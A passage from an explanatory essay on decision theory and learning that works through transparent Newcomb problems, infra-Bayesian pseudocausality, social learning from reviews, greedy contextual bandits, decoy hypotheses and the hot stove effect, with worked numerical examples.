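Let heaven be worth 1 and hell 0. The agent chooses A and expects 0.7. If chance decides the results, nobody could expect to do better, so the agent's expected shortfall is zero. If instead one of four fixed worlds is real, someone who knew which one would reach heaven in all but the last, where neither action leads there, with a probability of 0.85. The agent now falls short by 0.15 on average, and by the full 1 in the world where only B leads to heaven.

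The shortfall depends on the division. It is zero again if A leads to heaven in every world where B does, and 0.3 if B leads to heaven in every world where A leads to hell.

In the commenter's more realistic example, we may believe that quantum events are truly random when a deeper theory would predict them. A strategy that looks optimal to someone who knows only quantum theory could then look suicidal to someone who knew the deeper theory. Similarly, the controlled collapse is a trap if each possible string vacuum counts as a separate hypothesis, but a gamble with a best strategy if a theory supplies probabilities for the vacua.

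Hell is just as permanent however the choice is described. The description changes only the standard of comparison, and therefore the sense in which the agent has failed to learn. It can still matter in practice, because a hidden fact may leave traces that the agent could look for before acting, while a pure chance event leaves none.

### A situation that hides the evidence

In transparent Newcomb, the agent lacks evidence even though no danger keeps it from gathering any. In Demski's version, from *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a small glass box contains $100 and a large glass box may contain $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes. The real agent then finds the large box full if the simulated agent took only that box, and empty if it took both.

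Suppose an agent departs from its habit in 5% of rounds, chosen by a pseudorandom rule that the predictor can also compute. Over 1,000 rounds, two agents with opposite habits would see the following results.

| Habit on seeing a full large box | Rounds with the box full | What the agent does in those rounds | Rounds with the box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 950 | Always takes one box | 50 |
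| Takes both boxes | 50 | Always takes one box | 950 |

Each agent sees a full box only when it is about to take one box. Each therefore becomes certain that it takes one box whenever it sees that the box is full, which Demski finds jarring in an agent whose habit is to take both. Neither agent ever learns what taking both boxes would pay when the box is full, so its expectation for doing so can be anything, as the first section reported. The agent with the habit of taking one box loses $900 in each of its 50 experiments, because the predictor foresees them and empties the box.

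One exploration rule forbids an agent from being too sure of what it will do. When the agent sees a full box, it is certain that it will take one box, so the rule makes it take both. Demski calls this "a really weird reason to 2-box". The predictor foresees that the agent would take both, so it never shows the agent a full box.

If the predictor erred 1% of the time, an agent would get some evidence, but that evidence might lead it to a worse policy. An agent that took both boxes when the large one was full would receive $1,100 and might learn to do so every time. It would then average 0.01 × $1,100 + 0.99 × $100 = $110 a round. An agent that takes only the large box when it is full, and both when it is empty, averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100 = $991.

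With a perfect predictor, then, neither more trials nor more patience can correct the agent's expectation for taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. The agent's prior sets that expectation, which can determine what the agent chooses.

### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesianism has a formal condition that distinguishes the perfect predictor from the slightly unreliable one. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes an adversary called Murphy who selects the worst case from the set.

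To represent a predictor, the post writes out one environment for each policy the predictor might have forecast. If the agent acts against the forecast, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids every environment where the agent has any chance of reaching Nirvana. This usually forces him to select a correct forecast.

In the post's version of transparent Newcomb, the large box holds $100 or nothing and the other box holds $1. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and the agent's policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

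1. Suppose Murphy selects the false forecast that the agent always takes both.
2. The predictor then means to leave the large box empty, but 1% of the time it fills the box by mistake.
3. When that happens the agent takes one box, contradicts the forecast and reaches Nirvana. Murphy must therefore select the correct forecast.
4. With the correct forecast the policy is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. Always taking both is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2, so the agent prefers to take one box.

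If the predictor is perfect, Murphy can safely select the false forecast, because the large box is always empty and the agent takes both, as forecast. The agent never encounters a full box, so it cannot prove the forecast wrong. In the worst case its policy is worth only $1, the same as always taking both, so it has no reason to prefer either policy.

Pseudocausality is the condition that fails here. It requires that if one policy can produce a certain distribution over histories, any other policy that would act identically in every history the distribution allows can produce it too. An agent that always takes both boxes can have the history "large box empty, takes both". An agent that takes one box only when the large box is full would act the same way in that history, but a perfect predictor never leaves the large box empty for this agent. In effect, the condition requires that if the predictor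 misjudges an agent, the agent has some chance of showing the error.

Pseudocausality excludes only some of the cases in which an agent's data are incomplete. XOR Blackmail satisfies it, since a misjudged homeowner might receive the letter and prove the predictor wrong, yet a homeowner who always pays never sees what would happen if she refused. The condition requires that a false forecast could come to light, not that the agent will ever observe the act it avoids.

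The post repairs the perfect case in two ways. The first adds an exploration coin whose result the predictor knows. The predictor expects an exploring agent to do the opposite of what it intends, so it fills the box if it wrongly thinks the agent intends to take both. The agent then sees a full box while intending to take only that one, and this intention contradicts the forecast. The second repair gives the misjudged agent an infinitesimal chance of seeing the full box, which is enough to deter Murphy when the reward is infinite. If Nirvana gave only the highest ordinary reward forever, Murphy could still risk a false forecast that was very unlikely to be exposed or would be exposed only far in the future. Both repairs lead the agent to the better policy, but neither lets it observe itself taking both boxes when the box is full.

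### Learning from simulated choices

The agent in transparent Newcomb goes wrong partly because it treats the full box as settled and considers only what to do next. *conditioning on conditionals* suggests choosing for the real agent and the copy in the predictor's head at the same time, so that the copy's choice can change what the real agent sees. The post calls this unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

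In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski suggests letting the agent doubt whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Suppose it sees a full box, cares only about real money, and gives probability s to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box earns the real agent $1,000 and taking both earns it $100. If it is real, taking one box earns $1,000 and taking both earns $1,100. Taking one box is therefore better when 900s > 100(1 − s), or s > 0.1. A perfect simulation looks the same as reality, so the agent can't learn s by examining the boxes, and its choice again depends on its prior.

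Demski also argues that the agent has data it doesn't use. It can run its own program on a made-up observation of a full box and record what the program does, even in rounds when the real box is empty. It can then compare those results with what it was paid. For the agent in the table whose habit is to take one box, the comparison would be as follows.

| What the program does when shown a full box | Rounds | What the real agent receives |
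|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 950 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 50 | $100 |

The agent can now see that being disposed to take both boxes costs it $900. A logical inductor learns what its own program would do on seeing a full box. Demski complains that nothing connects this knowledge to the decision in the right way, and he reports that he could not combine the pieces into a working algorithm.

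Even a working algorithm would need some variation to learn from, so an agent whose program takes one box in every round would have nothing to compare. The algorithm would also evaluate a disposition without showing what taking both boxes would have paid when the opaque box was full. And the diner would learn nothing about the food from it, as with the simulated explorers discussed earlier.

### Hypotheses that differ only about counterfactuals

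Sometimes an agent can try every act as often as it likes and still not learn which hypothesis is true. In the repeated Newcomb's problem discussed earlier, the predictor is perfect, the small box holds $1, and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The hypothesis that the contents are fixed and the hypothesis that they match the act can both be consistent with the predictor always being right. They then differ only about what the other act would have paid.

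| What the agent does | What it receives | What the other act would have paid if the contents were fixed | What the other act would have paid if the contents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $10 | $11 | $1 |
| Takes both | $1 | $0 | $10 |

Suppose the agent tosses a coin in each of 1,000 rounds and the predictor forecasts the coin. The agent takes one box 500 times and both boxes 500 times, and receives $5,500. If the contents were fixed, taking both boxes every time would have paid 500 × $11 + 500 × $1 = $6,000. If the contents had changed to match the agent's choices, it would have paid $1,000.

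The agent might try to settle the question by taking both boxes in the next 1,000 rounds, and it receives $1,000 each time. Someone who believes the contents are fixed can say that the predictor foresaw the change and left the opaque box empty in those rounds, so they don't show what it held in earlier ones. The same reply is available after a million rounds. Both hypotheses predict these results, so repeating the experiment doesn't help the agent decide between them.

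This gap in the evidence is a problem only for CDT, because a CDT agent has to have an opinion about the last two columns of the table. An EDT agent can decide without one once it has tried both acts. Its conditional expectations are then $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so it takes one box.

It is still unknown whether a logical inductor would keep believing in fixed contents forever. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says he tried and failed to show that this belief would lose out. A commenter suggests that the market might leave its price for the untaken act unchanged, in which case traders who bet on matching contents would lose nothing on that act and profit on the other. Demski replies that believers in fixed contents would move the price to $11, as described earlier, so the traders betting on matching contents would lose. The exchange ends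 without a proof either way, and the commenter observes that the result seems to depend on both what traders believe and how sharply they adjust their bets to the price.

### Hypotheses that agree with the truth for a long time

Other hypotheses make no unusual claims about the agent's choices but make the same predictions as the true hypothesis until some later date. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* worries about simple hypotheses in which somebody deliberately keeps the agent's predictions accurate until a critical moment, then exploits its trust. At that moment, the agent faces an irreversible decision with no earlier evidence to help it.

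Suppose that in one such hypothesis the deceiver strikes at round one million, and that this hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the truth. A simplicity prior makes it 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable than the truth. After 999,999 accurate predictions that ratio is unchanged, because both hypotheses give the same predictions for those rounds. The record rules out only hypotheses in which the deceiver strikes earlier.

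A deceiver can also choose a moment when the agent has a lot to lose. If the agent would lose five million rounds' worth of reward under the hypothesis by acting normally in round one million, the expected loss is nearly five rounds' worth, and a precaution that gives up one round's reward is worth taking. The commenter points out that Kosoy's delegating agents take such a precaution, because they hand the decision to their adviser at this point and so can use the adviser's knowledge where their own trials could not help.

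No experiment can distinguish a perfect simulation from the real world, however long an agent waits. An agent that cares only about its own experiences can ignore the possibility that it is in one, but an agent that gives to charity can't. If it has probability q of living in a simulation where its gifts reach nobody, the expected value of a gift is 1 − q times what it would otherwise be.

### Are untried options a special embarrassment?

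A defender of EDT or CDT can argue that the objection applies equally to every learner, since every learner relies on its prior for beliefs that evidence can't settle. Nobody rejects probability theory because it can't rule out a perfect simulation. On this view, an agent should eliminate the hypotheses it can, then choose among the rest by how plausible they seem. Demski describes this position in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* as the best that an agent following Permissive CDT could hope for, though he rejects it.

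The natural reply is that the agent lacks evidence about an untried option because of its own choice, whereas the diner can't learn next Tuesday's physics today whatever he does. We can test both arguments by asking whether an agent with the opposite belief would have discovered the truth, and whether a single policy could do well whichever belief is true.

| The agent's untested belief | Would an agent with the opposite belief have found out? | Could one policy do well either way? |
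|---|---|---|
| The corner restaurant is bad | Yes, at the first dinner | Yes, by trying it once |
| The accelerator would destroy everything | Yes, perhaps fatally | No |
| Taking both from a full glass box would be a disaster | No, it would find the box empty | Yes, by taking one box |
| The contents of the opaque box were fixed | No | Yes, in money received, by taking one box |
| Disaster will strike in round one million | Not before that round | Only if some precaution is cheap enough |

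The diner's belief keeps him from evidence that anyone else could get with one dinner. If he is impatient, he may be right not to seek it, but he is still not in the same position as someone wondering whether the world is a perfect simulation.

As it stands, the reply would also count against the agent in the accelerator case. That agent's choice also removes the evidence, but no other agent could have done well in both cases, so relying on the prior is no more embarrassing there than it is for next Tuesday's physics. The complaint against the diner therefore requires both that his choice hides the evidence and that a better policy was available.

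I think the two Newcomb cases are a problem for a different reason. No choice would have revealed the missing fact, so parity excuses the agent for not knowing it. But the agent could have done well anyway by comparing how much its different habits earn. Instead, an EDT agent facing the full glass box, or a CDT agent facing the opaque one, bases its choice on the one number that nothing can check. A CDT defender will object that money received is the wrong measure, because it compares agents who faced differently filled boxes. An EDT agent can't make that objection, since its theory relies on such correlations everywhere else.

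Comparing habits also assumes, without testing it, that the predictor will keep treating the agent as it has so far. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind about the future.

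## Whether the problem arises in practice

The cases so far show that a false belief about an untried option can persist, but most of them were designed to show this. *Musings on Exploration* argues that such beliefs should rarely persist in an agent nobody has set out to mislead, at least if the agent already knows a fair amount about its world.

### The argument from simplicity

The argument concerns an agent that avoids a harmless act because it falsely believes the act would do permanent damage. The agent could come to believe this in two ways, and the post responds to both.

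The feared damage may follow from a general law, in which case the agent can look for the law's effects where a test is safe, as with the particle accelerator. Small tests in uninhabited places, together with some modelling, are enough to show what launching a nuclear arsenal would do. The same method can show that a feared danger isn't real. Suppose an agent puts the odds that an act is ruinous at 10 to 1 in favour, and it can run five harmless tests, each with an independent 80% chance of showing a sign of the danger if the danger exists. If all five show nothing, the odds become about 300 to 1 against the danger.

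Alternatively, the feared damage may be an isolated exception that the agent could discover only by acting. Here the post relies on the simplicity prior, which penalises the extra law needed to describe the exception. The post concludes that irrational fear of harmless acts is unlikely to matter in practice, especially if the agent can hand doubtful decisions to a human while it is still learning.

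A commenter replies that the claim about evidence elsewhere is "not quite true". The deceiver who keeps every prediction accurate until a critical moment leaves no evidence before then, and the kind of vacuum we live in may not leave any either.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. The diner thinks that the corner restaurant's food is bad, as it is in many restaurants, and this requires no violation of the laws of nature. A world where the unknown option yields 0 takes no more bits to describe than one where it yields 0.8, so simplicity gives him no reason to change his mind. The value of information should protect him instead, since a patient diner would go once to find out.

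However, a real agent may be unable to weigh that value exactly. The same commenter points out that the policy that is best by an agent's own beliefs is harder to compute than an exploring rule such as Thompson sampling, and suspects that computing it is infeasible even for a short list of simple hypotheses. Real agents therefore use shortcuts. The one that needs the least computation is the greedy algorithm, which picks whatever looks best at the moment.

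### When every customer follows the reviews

People who choose products by online reviews behave much like a greedy algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time and each choose once between two products. Each product has a fixed, unknown probability of satisfying a customer. Every customer sees all earlier choices and results, including a few initial reviews of each product, and cares only about their own purchase. An unbiased customer picks the product with the higher average result so far.

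Suppose two restaurants satisfy 60% and 50% of their customers, each starts with one review, and customers go to the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance that the better restaurant's first review is bad and the other's is good. The better restaurant's average is then 0 and the other's can never fall to 0, so nobody visits the better one again. There is another 20% chance that both first reviews are bad. Customers then choose at random until somebody has a good dinner. That first good dinner is at the worse restaurant 45% of the time, and everyone goes there from then on. So customers settle on the worse restaurant forever at least 29% of the time.

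More reviews make failure less likely, but by less than we might expect. Failure can happen even if some early reviews of the better restaurant are good, as long as its early average is somewhat too low and the other restaurant's average never falls below it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that with N initial reviews of each product, the chance that nobody ever chooses the better one again is at least of the order of 1/√N if the difference Δ in quality is at most about 1/√N. For larger differences, their bound falls exponentially with NΔ². They don't specify the constants, but we can estimate the chance directly for these two restaurants.

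| Initial reviews of each restaurant | Chance that all of the better one's are bad | Chance that customers settle on the worse one forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | At least 29% |
| 10 | 0.01% | At least 9% |
| 100 | About 10⁻⁴⁰ | At least about 0.5% |

(The last row relies on a normal approximation.)

Customers in the model may value a product with n reviews at anything within √(η/n) of its average, where a larger η allows a wider margin. Suppose η is 1 and an optimistic customer always uses the top of this range. A restaurant with 10 reviews averaging 0.4 is then worth about 0.72 to him, and one with 1,000 reviews averaging 0.5 is worth about 0.53, so he tries the restaurant with fewer reviews. His optimism has the same effect as forced exploration, even though he isn't trying to experiment.

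A wider margin reduces the chance of failure at best exponentially in η, and optimists achieve this rate. With a fixed margin, some chance of failure remains however many customers come, and removing it requires optimism that grows with the logarithm of their number. Pessimists, who use the bottom of the range, face about the same lower bound on the chance of failure as unbiased customers, however pessimistic they are. If a small fixed share of customers are optimists, the long-run guarantee is nearly as good as if all were, although the others take longer to settle on the better option.

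### Bayesian customers with correct priors

Banihashem and colleagues show that customers who update by Bayes' rule fail too. One of their results holds even when the prior is accurate, meaning that the true qualities are drawn from it. Suppose all customers expect 0.6 from the first restaurant and 0.5 from the second, and each goes to whichever has the higher expected quality given the reviews so far. Then the chance that nobody ever tries the second restaurant is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

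1. Let Z be the expected difference in quality between the first restaurant and the second, given the reviews so far. It starts at 0.1.
2. New reviews move Z up or down, but a Bayesian can't predict the direction. Today's Z is the average of what Z might be tomorrow.
3. Nobody tries the second restaurant until Z has fallen to 0 or below.
4. Stop watching at that moment, or after the last customer if it never comes. By step 2, the average value of Z when we stop is still 0.1.
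5. The cases in which somebody tries the second restaurant contribute at most 0 to that average. In the other cases Z is at most 1. So the other cases must have a probability of at least 0.1.

The bound can be far too low. If the customers know that the first restaurant's quality is exactly 0.6, they never try the second.

If the two qualities are independent, only the first restaurant's reviews determine whether anyone tries the second, so the second may well be better. This can happen without a dogmatic prior or a spurious law of nature. Because each customer eats only once, each also chooses correctly, but everyone who comes later is worse off. A single diner who chose between the restaurants every week would have more reason to experiment, though Rothschild's patient seller shows that even he might stop too soon.

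### Varied circumstances as a substitute for exploration

The customers in this model are identical, but real customers differ, and a single agent's circumstances change from day to day. This variation can lead a greedy chooser to try every option without intending to explore. Suppose the diner values his usual place at 0.5 and the corner restaurant at 0.3 plus a craving for fish that varies uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. He goes to the corner restaurant whenever the craving exceeds 0.2, which happens one evening in six, so he learns how good it is. If he had valued it at 0.1 plus the craving, he would never have gone, because even the strongest craving would have raised its value only to 0.4.

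Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out when this is enough. In their setting, a doctor chooses between two treatments for a series of patients. Each patient has measured features, and the benefit of a treatment is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the doctor doesn't know. The doctor always gives each patient the treatment currently estimated to benefit them most, since anything else may be unethical.

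Their condition, "covariate diversity", requires that whatever the doctor currently believes, each treatment looks best for a group of patients large and varied enough to reveal all its weights. For example, suppose patients have two features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the first treatment looks better for some patients, the second looks better for patients with the opposite features, who are just as common. Each treatment therefore goes to about half the patients, however wrong the doctor is. Under this condition and some standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy doctor's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in general.

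The condition fails if one treatment can seem worse for every patient. This can happen when each treatment's benefit includes a fixed amount that is the same for all patients, because the doctor may underestimate that amount for one treatment so badly that no combination of features makes up for it. The diner who values the corner restaurant at 0.1 is in the same position. The theorem also covers only two treatments. With more than two, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues show only that the greedy doctor succeeds with some probability.

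Since a doctor may not know whether patients vary enough, "Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits" proposes an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts out greedy and begins to explore only if a statistical test shows that its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. The test can identify a treatment that has not been given to enough varied patients, which makes a false belief about it hard to correct, but it can't show whether the treatment is any good.

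Some evidence suggests that greedy choice often works on real data. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others that compared algorithms on 524 public datasets from fields such as medicine and language processing. The greedy algorithm did better than a wide range of others on more than 400 datasets. But the records in a dataset don't change in response to the algorithm, so the study doesn't test Newcomblike problems.

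### Decoys

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact criterion for when greedy choice can fail. Their chooser has a finite list of hypotheses about each option's average reward, one of which is true. Each round, it finds the hypothesis that best fits its noisy results and takes the option with the highest average reward under that hypothesis.

A false hypothesis is a "decoy" if the option it ranks first is not the best but pays, on average, exactly what the hypothesis predicts. In the choice between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an unknown option that really pays 0.8, the hypothesis that the unknown option pays 0 is a decoy, because it ranks the safe option first and correctly predicts its payoff.

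Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the list contains no decoy, the greedy chooser's expected loss grows only logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If the list does contain a decoy, and the chooser starts with one result from each option, there is a positive probability that it forever takes the option that would be best if the decoy were true.

Greedy choice succeeds, for instance, if the chooser knows that the two options' average rewards add up to 1.3. Once it has learned that the safe option averages 0.5, it knows that the other averages 0.8. Taking the inferior option always reveals that it is inferior, so neither option can be a decoy.

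Learning can fail, for example, when a seller knows that profit follows a curve of a certain shape with a single peak, but not where the peak is. Suppose the true profit at price x is 0.8 − (x − 0.6)², so the best price is 0.6. At a price of 0.1 the seller earns 0.55. Another curve, 0.55 − (x − 0.1)², gives the same profit at that price but has its peak there. A seller who believes in the second curve charges 0.1, earns the 0.55 he expects, and so keeps charging 0.1, losing 0.25 a round compared with the best price. A seller can get stuck at other prices in the same way, sometimes with little loss. At 0.5 he would lose only 0.01 a round.

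This example is a problem for the argument from simplicity. The false curve has the same form and the same kind of parameters as the true one. It contains no special law about untried prices, so a simplicity prior gives no grounds for penalising it.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where payoffs are a weighted sum of an option's features and those where the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. If circumstances also vary enough, the decoys disappear in the first kind of problem, which is consistent with Bastani and colleagues' results. Varied circumstances help less in the second kind, where decoys remain common because the agent can learn little from a result in one situation about distant ones.

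The theorem doesn't show that failures are frequent. Slivkins and colleagues warn that the probability of getting stuck may be very small. Their general lower bound shrinks exponentially as the ratio of the number of options to the square of the smallest difference between hypotheses grows. With two options and a difference of 0.1, that ratio is 200, so the bound doesn't indicate how often failures actually occur. The example of the two restaurants shows that they can still be frequent.

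Where no decoy exists, the greedy algorithm succeeds, but so does any method that stops taking an option once its results have shown that option to be inferior.

### Hot stoves and learning traps

A chooser who has one bad experience with an option whose results vary may drop it and never learn that the experience was atypical. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. Their evidence comes from models of learning.

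An example shows how strong the effect is. The diner's usual restaurant is worth exactly 0.5, and he tries a new one that satisfies him 60% of the time. He keeps going to the new one as long as at least half of his dinners there have been good. He has a 40% chance of leaving after the first dinner. The chance that bad dinners outnumber good ones at some point is 0.4/0.6, so two diners in three eventually abandon a restaurant that is better than their usual one. If the new restaurant gave them a steady 0.6, none of them would leave. A learner of this kind therefore comes to avoid variable options even if he has no dislike of risk.

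In experiments, people also develop false beliefs of this kind by generalising too widely. In *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) asked participants to decide which of a series of bees to approach. A combination of features determined whether a bee was dangerous. Some participants found out whether a bee was dangerous only if they approached it, while others found out either way. The first group was more likely to settle on an overly simple rule, which led them to avoid harmless bees as well as dangerous ones.

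Suppose that only striped bees with long wings sting, and that half of all bees have each feature, independently of the other. Someone who avoids all striped bees is never stung, but needlessly avoids the quarter of bees that are striped and harmless. They get no evidence that their rule is wrong, because they avoid every bee that could provide it. Unlike the diner's low opinion of one restaurant, this mistake comes from trying to learn from similar cases, which is the ability that makes varied circumstances useful.

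### What raises and lowers the risk

Other people's experience helps only if those people have chosen differently. The restaurant customers share every review and still all get stuck on the worse restaurant, because they draw the same conclusion from the same unlucky early reviews. If the same two restaurants had branches in a hundred towns, and each town had its own ten initial reviews, we would expect at least nine towns to get stuck on the worse one. People in those towns could discover the mistake by comparing their records with other towns'.

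An agent that faces a decision only once can't learn from its own trials, so other agents' experience matters most to it. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that such an agent might learn from simpler agents, like the one with the slightly smaller brain. Each simpler agent would run some risk of an irreversible mistake, the commenter adds, but few would make one. The post's author replies that agents that follow the standard exploration rule would still explore infinitely often, so learning from others doesn't by itself reduce their exploration.

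Some of these remedies are unavailable when a loss is irreversible. A customer who is optimistic about a new restaurant can go back to his old one after a bad dinner, and a doctor can change treatments for the next patient. But when a bad outcome can't be undone, optimism makes an agent more likely to suffer it. The agent then has to rely on small-scale tests, other people's records and the improbability of special laws. The argument from simplicity is most useful in these cases.

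The results on greedy choice also assume that an option's payoff doesn't depend on what others expect the agent to do. When it does, varied circumstances may correct an EDT agent but not a CDT agent. Suppose that in the earlier repeated Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and $10 or nothing in the opaque box, the amount in the transparent box varies evenly from day to day between $0 and $20. Suppose also that an EDT agent has always taken both boxes and wrongly expects only $2 from taking just the opaque one. On about one day in ten, the transparent box holds less than $2, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The predictor foresees this because the choice follows from the agent's ordinary rule rather than a random device, so the agent finds $10. A CDT agent takes both boxes every day, however little the transparent one holds, so it never sees what happens when it takes only the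 opaque one.
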